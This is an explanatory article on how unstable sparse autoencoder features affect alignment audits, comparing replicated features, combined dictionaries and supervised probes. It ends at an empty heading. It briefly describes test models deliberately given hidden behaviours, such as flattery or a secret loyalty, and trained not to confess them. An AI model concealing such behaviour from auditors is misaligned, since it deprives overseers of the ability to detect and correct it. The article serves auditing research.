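# Auditing AI models when learned features are unstable: replicated features, combined dictionaries or supervised probes

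## Sparse autoencoders, probes and why training runs disagree

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many simpler parts, called features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, which is why SAEs interest people who audit models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. An auditor with a complete list of the concepts inside a model could in principle search that list for signs of deception or a secret loyalty. But two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points (seeds) learn partly different features, and so do SAEs of different sizes. It is therefore unclear how much an auditor can conclude from any one SAE.

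### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation and written $x$ below. The list has a fixed length $d$, for instance 768 in the small version of GPT-2. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on the idea that a model can represent many concepts but needs only a few of them for any one token. A much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero might therefore give each concept its own entry. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives "Arabic text" and citations in scientific papers as examples of what early SAE features turned out to mean.

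Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard SAE as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The encoder first subtracts $b_{pre}$, a learned offset of $d$ numbers, from the activation. It then multiplies the result by $W_{enc}$, a table of learned weights with $n$ rows, and adds $b_{enc}$, which holds one learned number per row. ReLU sets every negative result to zero, which gives $z$, a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature is active when its number is above zero. Each column of the decoder's table, $W_{dec}$, is a direction in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by its entry in $z$ and adds up the results to produce $\hat{x}$, the rebuilt activation. Each feature therefore has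 a direction (its decoder column) and a rule for when it is active (its encoder row and its entry in $b_{enc}$). The $n$ features make up the dictionary, whose size, $n$, is usually far larger than $d$. Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million features for GPT-4.

Nobody labels anything in this process. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

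The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the entries of $z$, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty drives most entries to zero, as intended, but it also shrinks the entries that should stay large. Researchers have to find a suitable $\lambda$ by trial and error.

Gao and colleagues preferred a blunter rule, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

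$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}))$$

The penalty is then unnecessary, and the loss is just the reconstruction term. With the same number of active features, their TopK SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU SAEs, and the advantage grew with dictionary size. TopK has since become a common choice.

### Linear probes and how to score them

A linear probe is the labelled counterpart of an SAE. Someone collects examples that contain the thing to be detected and examples that do not, records the model's activations on both, and fits a single direction $w$ and an offset $b$ that separate the two groups. The score of a new activation is

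$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

and the probe raises a flag when the score passes a chosen threshold. For a whole prompt, the linear probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe averages $w \cdot x$ over the tokens. A probe therefore answers one question, the one its labels pose, whereas an SAE offers thousands of directions and leaves it to people to work out what they mean.

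SAEs and probes can also be combined. A sparse probe is a classifier limited to $k$ of the SAE's features. (This $k$ is separate from the $k$ in TopK.) Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, choose the features whose average activity differs most between the positive and negative examples, then fit a linear classifier to only those features.

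Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives a detector catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. Hanley and McNeil explained in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) that the area equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because AUROC covers all thresholds, it can hide poor performance at the strict thresholds a working monitor needs. Tyagi and Heimersheim also report the share of positives caught when only 1% of negatives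 trigger an alarm.

### Detection and search

Audits involve two jobs, detection and search. In detection, the auditor already knows the danger and looks for instances of it. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini, Google's language model. In search, the auditor does not know what is wrong with the model, or whether anything is. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for testing this kind of audit. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained it not to confess when asked. The auditor has to name the behaviour without seeing a description of it.

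This division follows one that Peng and colleagues draw between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. They describe the concept as an input to detection and an output of search. A concept is "unknown" here if the auditor could not have specified it beforehand, even if it is familiar once found. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs can be weak at acting on known concepts and still be powerful tools for discovering unknown ones.

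Unstable features cause different problems in detection and search. In detection, the auditor has labelled test examples, so a dictionary that lacks a useful feature gets a lower score, and the auditor can switch to another dictionary or to a probe. In search, the auditor has no such check, because the dictionary supplies the list of candidates. If the feature for a secret loyalty is absent from one training run, the auditor can't tell from that run that it is missing.

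### The seed experiment

Braun and colleagues reported in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) that their training runs were robust to the random seed, but they compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose tested this directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The two runs used the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order and differed only in their seed.

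Comparing the results takes some care, because features come in no particular order and number 12 in one dictionary may correspond to number 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that gives every feature in one dictionary its own partner in the other and makes the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. Their measure of similarity was the cosine of the angle between two directions:

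$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The two researchers, both members of the research group EleutherAI, paired the features twice, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. The 0.7 threshold is a convention, but it has some basis, since EleutherAI explained in an earlier post on the work that it excludes over 99% of the features for which the two pairings disagree.

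The cosines fell into two clusters, close matches and poor ones. By the definition above, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. The earlier post gave 53% for a pair of the same size on the same layer, so the exact share deserves little weight. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Adding more runs produced matches for more features, but slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

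A good number of the unmatched features have clear meanings, though on average they are somewhat harder to explain than the matched ones. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation for each feature and scored the explanations from 0 to 1 by how well they predicted when the feature was active. One feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and was for characters embedded in longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this case for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are, but it does show that a single run can miss a feature that people would readily understand.

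The overlap between two runs also depends on how they are trained. In the Pythia experiments, it rose with longer training and fell with a larger dictionary or a larger $k$. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found the same effect of $k$ on the smaller Pythia-70m in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. About 64% of features had a match in both of two retrained dictionaries at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. The last figure partly reflects a failed dictionary, in which only 21% of features were active often enough to assess, but even among those only about 16% had matches in both.

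The sparsity rule makes a difference too. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained with the L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at matched sparsity, which may explain why earlier work on ReLU SAEs had been so reassuring. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirmed the order on GPT-2 and also measured what the extra stability costs:

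| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | Average active features | Features that recur in at least 95% of retrained dictionaries | Variance of activations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81% | 83% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 89% |

An auditor could therefore get a more repeatable dictionary by going back to ReLU, but that dictionary would capture less of the model's activity.

### Why equally good runs can disagree

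Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the shape of the loss, which is nonconvex: it has many separate low points, and the seed determines which of them a run ends in. Ordinary linear probes largely escape this problem. Tyagi and Heimersheim fit theirs by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, a loss with a single lowest point, so two runs on the same labelled examples end with the same direction. (More elaborate probes are another matter, and Kramár and colleagues found that nonlinear ones varied a good deal with the seed.)

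An SAE's loss can have several low points without one being correct and the rest mistakes, as a small example shows. Each activation consists of two numbers, so it is a point in a plane, and there are two dictionaries of three features each. Dictionary A has directions of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary B has them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

The directions of A divide the plane into three wedges of 120 degrees. Any point lies inside a wedge or on its edge, and a sum of the two bordering directions, with coefficients of zero or more, reaches it exactly. For a point at distance $r$ from the centre and at angle $\theta$ from the first border of its wedge, the coefficients are

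$$\alpha = \frac{r \sin(120^\circ - \theta)}{\sin 120^\circ}, \qquad \beta = \frac{r \sin \theta}{\sin 120^\circ}$$

The same holds for B, whose wedges are the same shape but rotated by 60 degrees. For example, dictionary A rebuilds the point (0, 1), which lies at 90 degrees, as 0.58 times its 0-degree direction plus 1.15 times its 120-degree direction. Dictionary B uses 1.15 times its 60-degree direction plus 0.58 times its 180-degree direction. Both reconstructions are exact, and neither dictionary ever needs more than two active features.

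The reconstruction error is therefore zero for both. If the data lie evenly around the centre, the average L1 penalty is also equal, so A and B have the same loss. Yet every direction in A is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in B, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. A match at the 0.7 threshold requires an angle below about 46 degrees, so by the usual count A and B have no features in common.

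A turn of 60 degrees is the worst case in this example. If B were A turned by a random angle, its features would pass the threshold about three times in four. The coefficients above are also ideal. A real encoder computes each one from a single weighted sum and would only approximate them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) notes this gap for SAEs in general.

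There is evidence that trained SAEs behave in much this way. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane, and trained TopK SAEs on them from several seeds. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing. A shared plane is therefore enough to cause instability, though it may not account for every unstable feature in a real model. Real models seem to contain structures that could have this effect. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, colours and temperatures along smooth curves and surfaces instead of single directions, and they argue that different runs can divide up such a shape in different but equally valid ways.

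### The answers open to an auditor

An auditor can accept only features that recur across seeds and dictionary sizes. This requires estimating each feature's reappearance probability, the chance that a newly trained SAE contains a close match. The auditor can also combine several dictionaries, since one run may find features that another missed. If the danger is known and examples exist, a linear probe can replace the dictionary. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that probes have the advantage of supervision, which SAEs lack. An auditor may also keep a single dictionary and treat its features as hypotheses to check by other means, such as ablation, which removes a feature's contribution to see how the model's output changes. Finally, the auditor can replace learned dictionaries with other units, such as the model's own neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs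 and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) consider neurons a stronger basis for interpretability than researchers commonly assume.

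## Counting only features that recur across seeds and dictionary sizes

An auditor who distrusts a single training run can train more dictionaries from other seeds. A feature that seems to represent deception is less likely to be an accident if it recurs in those dictionaries, and the auditor can set it aside if it never does. The strictness of this test depends on what counts as the same feature and on how many reruns the auditor can do.

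### The case for replication

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for replication. It points out that the common uses of features already assume repeatability. Researchers draw conclusions about a model by ablating a feature or amplifying it to steer the output, and they publish dictionaries with explanations for others to reuse. If another seed would have produced a different feature, a conclusion based on the first may hold only for that one dictionary. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem, because in a TopK SAE it keeps falling as $k$ rises, even where the features become less repeatable.

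Song and colleagues argue that dividing activations into SAE features is more useful when the features are stable. This is their reply to the objection that SAE features are only a useful way of dividing up activations, so nobody should expect a unique set. They accept features from a single run for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by a measured degree of stability. An audit finding is such a claim, since a developer might retrain or hold back a model because of it.

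Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|a_i \cdot a'_j|}{\lVert a_i \rVert \, \lVert a'_j \rVert}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the decoder columns of two runs with $n$ features each, and $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. Two opposite directions count as a perfect match because of the absolute value. A score of 1 means the dictionaries differ only in the order, sign and length of their directions.

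On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features scored 0.82. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model from Google, TopK SAEs with 65,536 features scored 0.79. Song and colleagues conclude that high consistency is achievable, although these scores come from the best settings in a sweep, which they chose using PW-MCC itself. Some features also matched poorly despite the high average. In a comparison of two Pythia runs, about 17% of the pairs had a cosine below 0.58. A language model rated how similar the explanations of paired features were, and these pairs averaged about 4 out of 10 or less, while the rest averaged 8.3.

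Tests on artificial data, where the true features are known, support the idea that agreement between runs is informative. Song and colleagues found that agreement rose and fell with the recovery of the true features during training. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared seven training methods on 16 kinds of artificial data and measured a correlation of 0.90 between agreement and recovery. But a correct feature can fail to recur. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data built from only 80, the learned features matched the true ones well (0.95), but two runs matched each other less well (0.77). The extra capacity meant that each run could learn any of several acceptable versions of a feature.

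The scores also depend heavily on training details. Song and colleagues measured only 0.47 on Pythia for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, far below TopK, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2 that ReLU SAEs were the more stable type. Inactive features may explain part of the conflict. Song and colleagues averaged over every feature, including many in their ReLU dictionaries that were almost never active, while Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that revives such features. The model matters too. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, scored 0.49 on Pythia and 0.74 on Gemma. An auditor therefore has to measure the stability of the SAE at hand rather than rely on published scores for its type.

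Song and colleagues ask researchers to report a consistency score for the whole dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, makes the same recommendation. Discarding every feature that fails to recur is a stricter policy, which neither proposes. Song and colleagues warn that researchers who rely on consistency may overlook rare features, such as those for low-resource languages or infrequent behaviours. In their Pythia runs, the 127 rarest features, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. A hidden behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions would probably correspond to rare features.

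### Estimating how often one feature reappears

A filter needs a score for each feature instead of one for the whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues supply one in the reappearance probability, which they estimate in four steps:

1. Train $N + 1$ SAEs on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed, and choose one of them as the anchor.
2. For each anchor feature, find the feature with the most similar decoder direction in each of the other $N$ dictionaries.
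3. Count a match wherever that cosine similarity is at least 0.7.
4. Divide the number of matches by $N$.

In symbols, with $e_i^{(0)}$ for the decoder direction of anchor feature $i$ and $e_j^{(k)}$ for that of feature $j$ in rerun $k$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7 \right\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Two anchor features may share the same match, which makes the method much cheaper than a one-to-one pairing. The shortcut hardly affects the outcome, since the Hungarian algorithm gave a nearly identical set of matched features.

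Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, so every anchor feature had 95 chances to reappear. The estimated probability of reappearing averaged about 0.75, but few features were near that value. The researchers call a feature stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of the features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the other 38% were spread between the two thresholds. More training helps only up to a point, since about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual amount.

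### What stable and unstable features do

Stable features were active more often than unstable ones, on an average of 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%. Gerasimov and colleagues also scored a language model's explanations of the features, and explanations of stable features received perfect scores about 4.5 times as often. Explanations of unstable features tended to describe spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while those of stable features more often described how words work together, as in the phrase "no longer" and related negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 was given only the explanations of 100 features, half of them stable, and correctly classified 88 as stable or unstable.

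Stable features also contribute more to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and measured how much of the activations' variance it still explained. They then put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Because stable features are active more often, they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Judging by the average frequencies, the unstable sets were active more often in total (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%, against 0.44%). Removing them still changed both measures only slightly, while removing the smaller stable sets did much more harm.

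An auditor who drops unstable features therefore loses little of what the SAE captures about ordinary text. This is limited reassurance, because the experiment measured averages over web text. A feature that matters only when a user mentions one particular country would barely change such an average, whether or not it was stable.

### How much a few reruns can prove

Very few auditors will train 96 SAEs. Song and colleagues find that two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate of PW-MCC, but that score averages over thousands of features. For a single feature, each rerun shows only whether it reappears. If it reappears with probability $p$ and the reruns are independent, it will reappear in all $N$ of them with probability $p^N$. The table gives the chance of passing three possible tests.

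| Reappearance probability | Matches in 2 of 2 reruns | Matches in 4 of 4 reruns | Matches in at least 3 of 4 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 24% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 66% | 95% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 81% | 99% |

A feature with a 0.5 probability of matching in each rerun passes two reruns 25% of the time. Requiring four matches out of four cuts that to 6%, but a feature with a probability of 0.9 then fails 34% of the time. Allowing one miss passes most features at 0.9, but also nearly a third of those at 0.5. To be 95% confident that a feature's probability is at least 0.95, an auditor would need 59 reruns with a match in every one, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05.

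Small tests work better for screening a whole dictionary, because so many features reappear either almost always or almost never. Suppose the stable features in the GPT-2 experiment always reappear and the unstable ones never do. The features in between must then have an average probability of reappearing of about 0.6 to give the overall mean of 0.75. If they all had exactly that probability, about four in five of the features that reappeared in both of two reruns would be stable. Two reruns are therefore a reasonable way to shorten a list of thousands of candidates, but a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a single feature that a finding depends on.

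These calculations also assume that the reruns vary everything that might matter. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same data order in every run, as did Lim and colleagues, who note that a shared order probably makes runs easier to match. A probability estimated this way reflects only the effect of the starting weights, and the features might recur less often if the data order also changed.

### Recurrence across dictionary sizes

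A stricter auditor might also want a feature to appear in both small and large dictionaries. Recurrence is harder to define across sizes, because a larger dictionary isn't simply a smaller one with features added. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and compared them by a method they call stitching. They add a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error grows, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added feature duplicates it.

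*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by two of the researchers, Bussmann and Leask, gives the counts for the step from 768 features to 1,536. The larger dictionary had 657 features with no counterpart in the smaller one above a cosine of 0.7. Adding these features to the smaller dictionary one at a time lowered the reconstruction error in 628 cases. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest feature in the smaller dictionary, for words such as "suggest" and "note", had a cosine of only 0.35. A rule that a feature must appear at both sizes would reject all 657, including the 628 that lowered the error.

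Other features fail to recur because they split. Bussmann and Leask found a single weekday feature in the 768-feature dictionary and separate features for individual days in one with 49,152. They describe the general feature's direction as close to the average of the separate ones. Whether the threshold recognises that relationship depends on geometry. If a feature splits into $m$ directions of equal length, each pair with cosine similarity $\rho$, the cosine between the average direction and any one of the $m$ is

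$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

Two directions at right angles each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with their average, which just passes the 0.7 threshold, while three have 0.58, which fails. Seven weekday directions would pass only if their similarity to one another were about 0.41 or more. Whether a split feature counts as recurring or as having disappeared therefore depends on how many parts it splits into and how similar they are.

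Features can also merge. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small SAE has three features for colours and three for shapes, so it needs two active features to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and then needs only one active feature, which lowers the sparsity penalty. To look for such compounds in a real model, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152-feature dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. With 2,304 parts, it accounted for 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, which suggests that many features in the large dictionary are at least partly compounds.

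Choosing the matching threshold is another difficulty. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, based on exploratory analysis, and the earlier post describes the 0.7 threshold as somewhat arbitrary. That threshold also mislabels some features as duplicates. Of the 879 features with a counterpart above 0.7, 281 (about a third) still lowered the error when added, so they carried something new.

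Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that users should try several and choose the one that suits the task. An auditor testing replication should therefore compare seeds at a fixed size. Seed stability has no consistent relation to size. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 features to 65,536, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Across sizes, an auditor can check more loosely whether a feature from one dictionary has a match or a recognisable set of parts in another. A feature that appears only in the largest dictionary may be missing from the smaller ones because they had no room for it.

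### Predicting stability from a single run

Most of the computing time in replication goes to training. In Song and colleagues' experiments, training each SAE took up to two days on one high-end graphics processor, and comparing two 65,536-feature dictionaries one-to-one took a few more hours. The comparison time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so quadrupling the number of features makes it 64 times as long. The time for nearest-match counting grows only with the square, but this method still requires the repeated training runs.

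Lim and colleagues tried to predict a feature's stability from a single dictionary. They called a Pythia-70m feature stable if it had a match in both retrained dictionaries and unstable if it had a match in neither. They then fitted a simple classifier to predict this label from six statistics. The first five are how often the feature is active, how strongly it activates, the size of its encoder weights, the size of its encoder offset, and how much the reconstruction error grows without the feature. The sixth, neighbour crowding, is the average cosine similarity between the feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. At $k = 64$ the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for frequency alone.

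Crowding was the best single predictor, at 0.816. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction. A feature in a crowded region might match a nearby direction by luck, so they compared when the matched features were active. The typical correlation across tokens was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best, so the matches seem to be the same features.

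A classifier fitted on Pythia-70m also worked on larger Pythia models. It scored 0.848 on Pythia-160m, compared with 0.852 for a classifier trained on that model's own labels, and lost about 0.015 on Pythia-410m. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because removing a feature changes the reconstruction error on a very different scale in that model. After Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads, which requires no labels, the score rose to 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2.

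These scores leave out the hardest cases, since features with a match in only one of the two reruns received no label. The two-rerun test that produced the labels also has the error rates given above. When the researchers used four reruns, neighbour crowding predicted the labels better, scoring 0.857 instead of 0.812, which suggests that noise in the two-rerun labels had lowered the earlier score.

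A more serious problem is the collapse at $k = 256$, where almost no features were stable. Lim and colleagues ruled out a badly chosen threshold by recalibrating it for each $k$. At most 15% of features then matched at $k = 256$, compared with between 66% and 84% at the two smaller values. The classifier's AUROC also fell, to 0.708, so it was least accurate on the dictionary with the fewest stable features. An auditor could reasonably use such a classifier to decide which features to examine first, but would still need at least one rerun to find out whether the dictionary as a whole had collapsed.

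### Training dictionaries to agree

Another way to save reruns is to change the training so that runs agree more often. The simplest proposal, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), adds a small penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live features that all three seeds had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty also killed about 90% of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive at $k = 40$. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600.

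Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from choosing a smaller dictionary, but they did not compare their result with an ordinary SAE of that size. Their baseline was also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of their unpenalised features had a decoder match above 0.7, and the penalty raised this to about 50%. Lim and colleagues reached 64% on the same model without a penalty, although they used half as many features and a shared data order. For an audit, the loss of coverage is the greater concern, because auditors can't learn anything from a dead feature.

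Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, put the features in a fixed order by training the SAE so that the first feature, the first two, the first three and so on must each reconstruct the activation as well as possible without the rest. On Gemma-2 2B, with 4,096 features, this made the leading features more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, which apply the same requirement to a few nested groups. The advantage reversed somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features, and the ordered SAEs were less stable over the whole dictionary. The gain was among the most important features, which an auditor is least likely to miss.

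Choi and colleagues calculate an SAE's feature activity during training by solving a separate optimisation problem for each activation, instead of using an encoder's approximation. They then update the dictionary from these better values. Across two image models and two small language models, the average similarity between matched features was 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six other SAE types but only 1.9% above the best of them. The consistency of matched features' activity improved more, by 13.3% over the best alternative. Training takes more computation, and the researchers have not tried the method on models with billions of parameters.

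Choi and colleagues' method increased agreement between seeds but not between dictionary sizes. On CLIP, an image model, they found that a golden retriever feature in their smaller dictionary corresponded to six narrower features in a dictionary four times as large, for details such as fur, tails and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same retriever feature at both sizes. The more repeatable features were also not better detectors. On 113 classification tasks with Pythia-160M, sparse probes limited to five features averaged an AUROC of 0.78 with Choi and colleagues' method and 0.80 with ordinary TopK SAEs.

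## Whether recurrence shows that a feature belongs to the model

Paulo and Belrose concluded from their seed experiment that an SAE provides a useful way to break up activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses. The features that recur across seeds may not form such a list either. A rerun with a new seed changes only the SAE's starting weights, while the language model and the text stay the same. A feature that recurs is therefore probably not an accident of the starting weights, but it could still reflect patterns in the text, or a choice that every run shared, without playing any part in how the model works.

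### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. For one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. For another, they kept the original embeddings, the lists of numbers a model looks up for each token, and randomised the rest. A third was Pythia before its first training step. As a negative control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token gave the model a different input each time it occurred.

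A language model then wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE. To score each explanation, it judged whether the feature was active on marked tokens in a set of passages. On Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. At the smallest model sizes, the trained models scored more clearly above the randomised ones. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

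One possible reason is that a random network still responds to the same token in a similar way each time. Language is already sparse, since any one word is absent from most sentences, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve or even increase this sparsity. They also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew at later layers in the trained models, as expected if later features are more abstract, while features in the randomised models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

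Heap and colleagues did not match features across seeds, so their experiment doesn't show how many of a random model's features recur. Many might, because the word patterns are the same in every run. An auditor could check a suspicious feature by training an SAE on a randomised copy of the model and looking for a feature that is active on the same tokens. Comparing directions would be meaningless because the two models represent text differently. A "deception" feature that is active only on the word "lie" could easily have a counterpart in the randomised model.

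### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one baseline, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values while the encoder learned. In a second, "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In a third, the encoder weights stayed random. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token.

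| SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy, one feature | Probe accuracy, five features | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test swaps some feature values between two words. For example, it moves values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language of Paris. The soft-frozen SAE did as well as the trained one on this test, and its explanations were nearly as accurate (0.88 compared with 0.90).

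Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they say that their baselines match trained SAEs. Across two language models and three layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probes and 20 of 30 on causal editing, even with only three seeds per SAE. But the margins are often small, so a good score doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

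A test for recurrence would identify these random decoders, although Korznikov and colleagues did not run one. Gemma's activations at this layer have 2,304 dimensions. If 73,728 directions are drawn evenly at random in that space, the one closest to any given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to it. Two frozen decoders with different seeds would therefore share no features at the usual 0.7 threshold. A soft-frozen direction that starts at right angles to a target can reach a cosine of at most 0.6 with that target. If two runs each move a feature this far towards the same target, the two features have a cosine of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is also below the threshold. The TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M averaged a cosine of about 0.8 between runs, so their directions must have moved much further from their random starts.

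Recurrence is evidence that a feature belongs to the model only if the runs start from independent initializations. If both runs used the same frozen random decoder, every feature would recur perfectly, whether or not it belonged to the model.

### Archetypal SAEs and shared starting points

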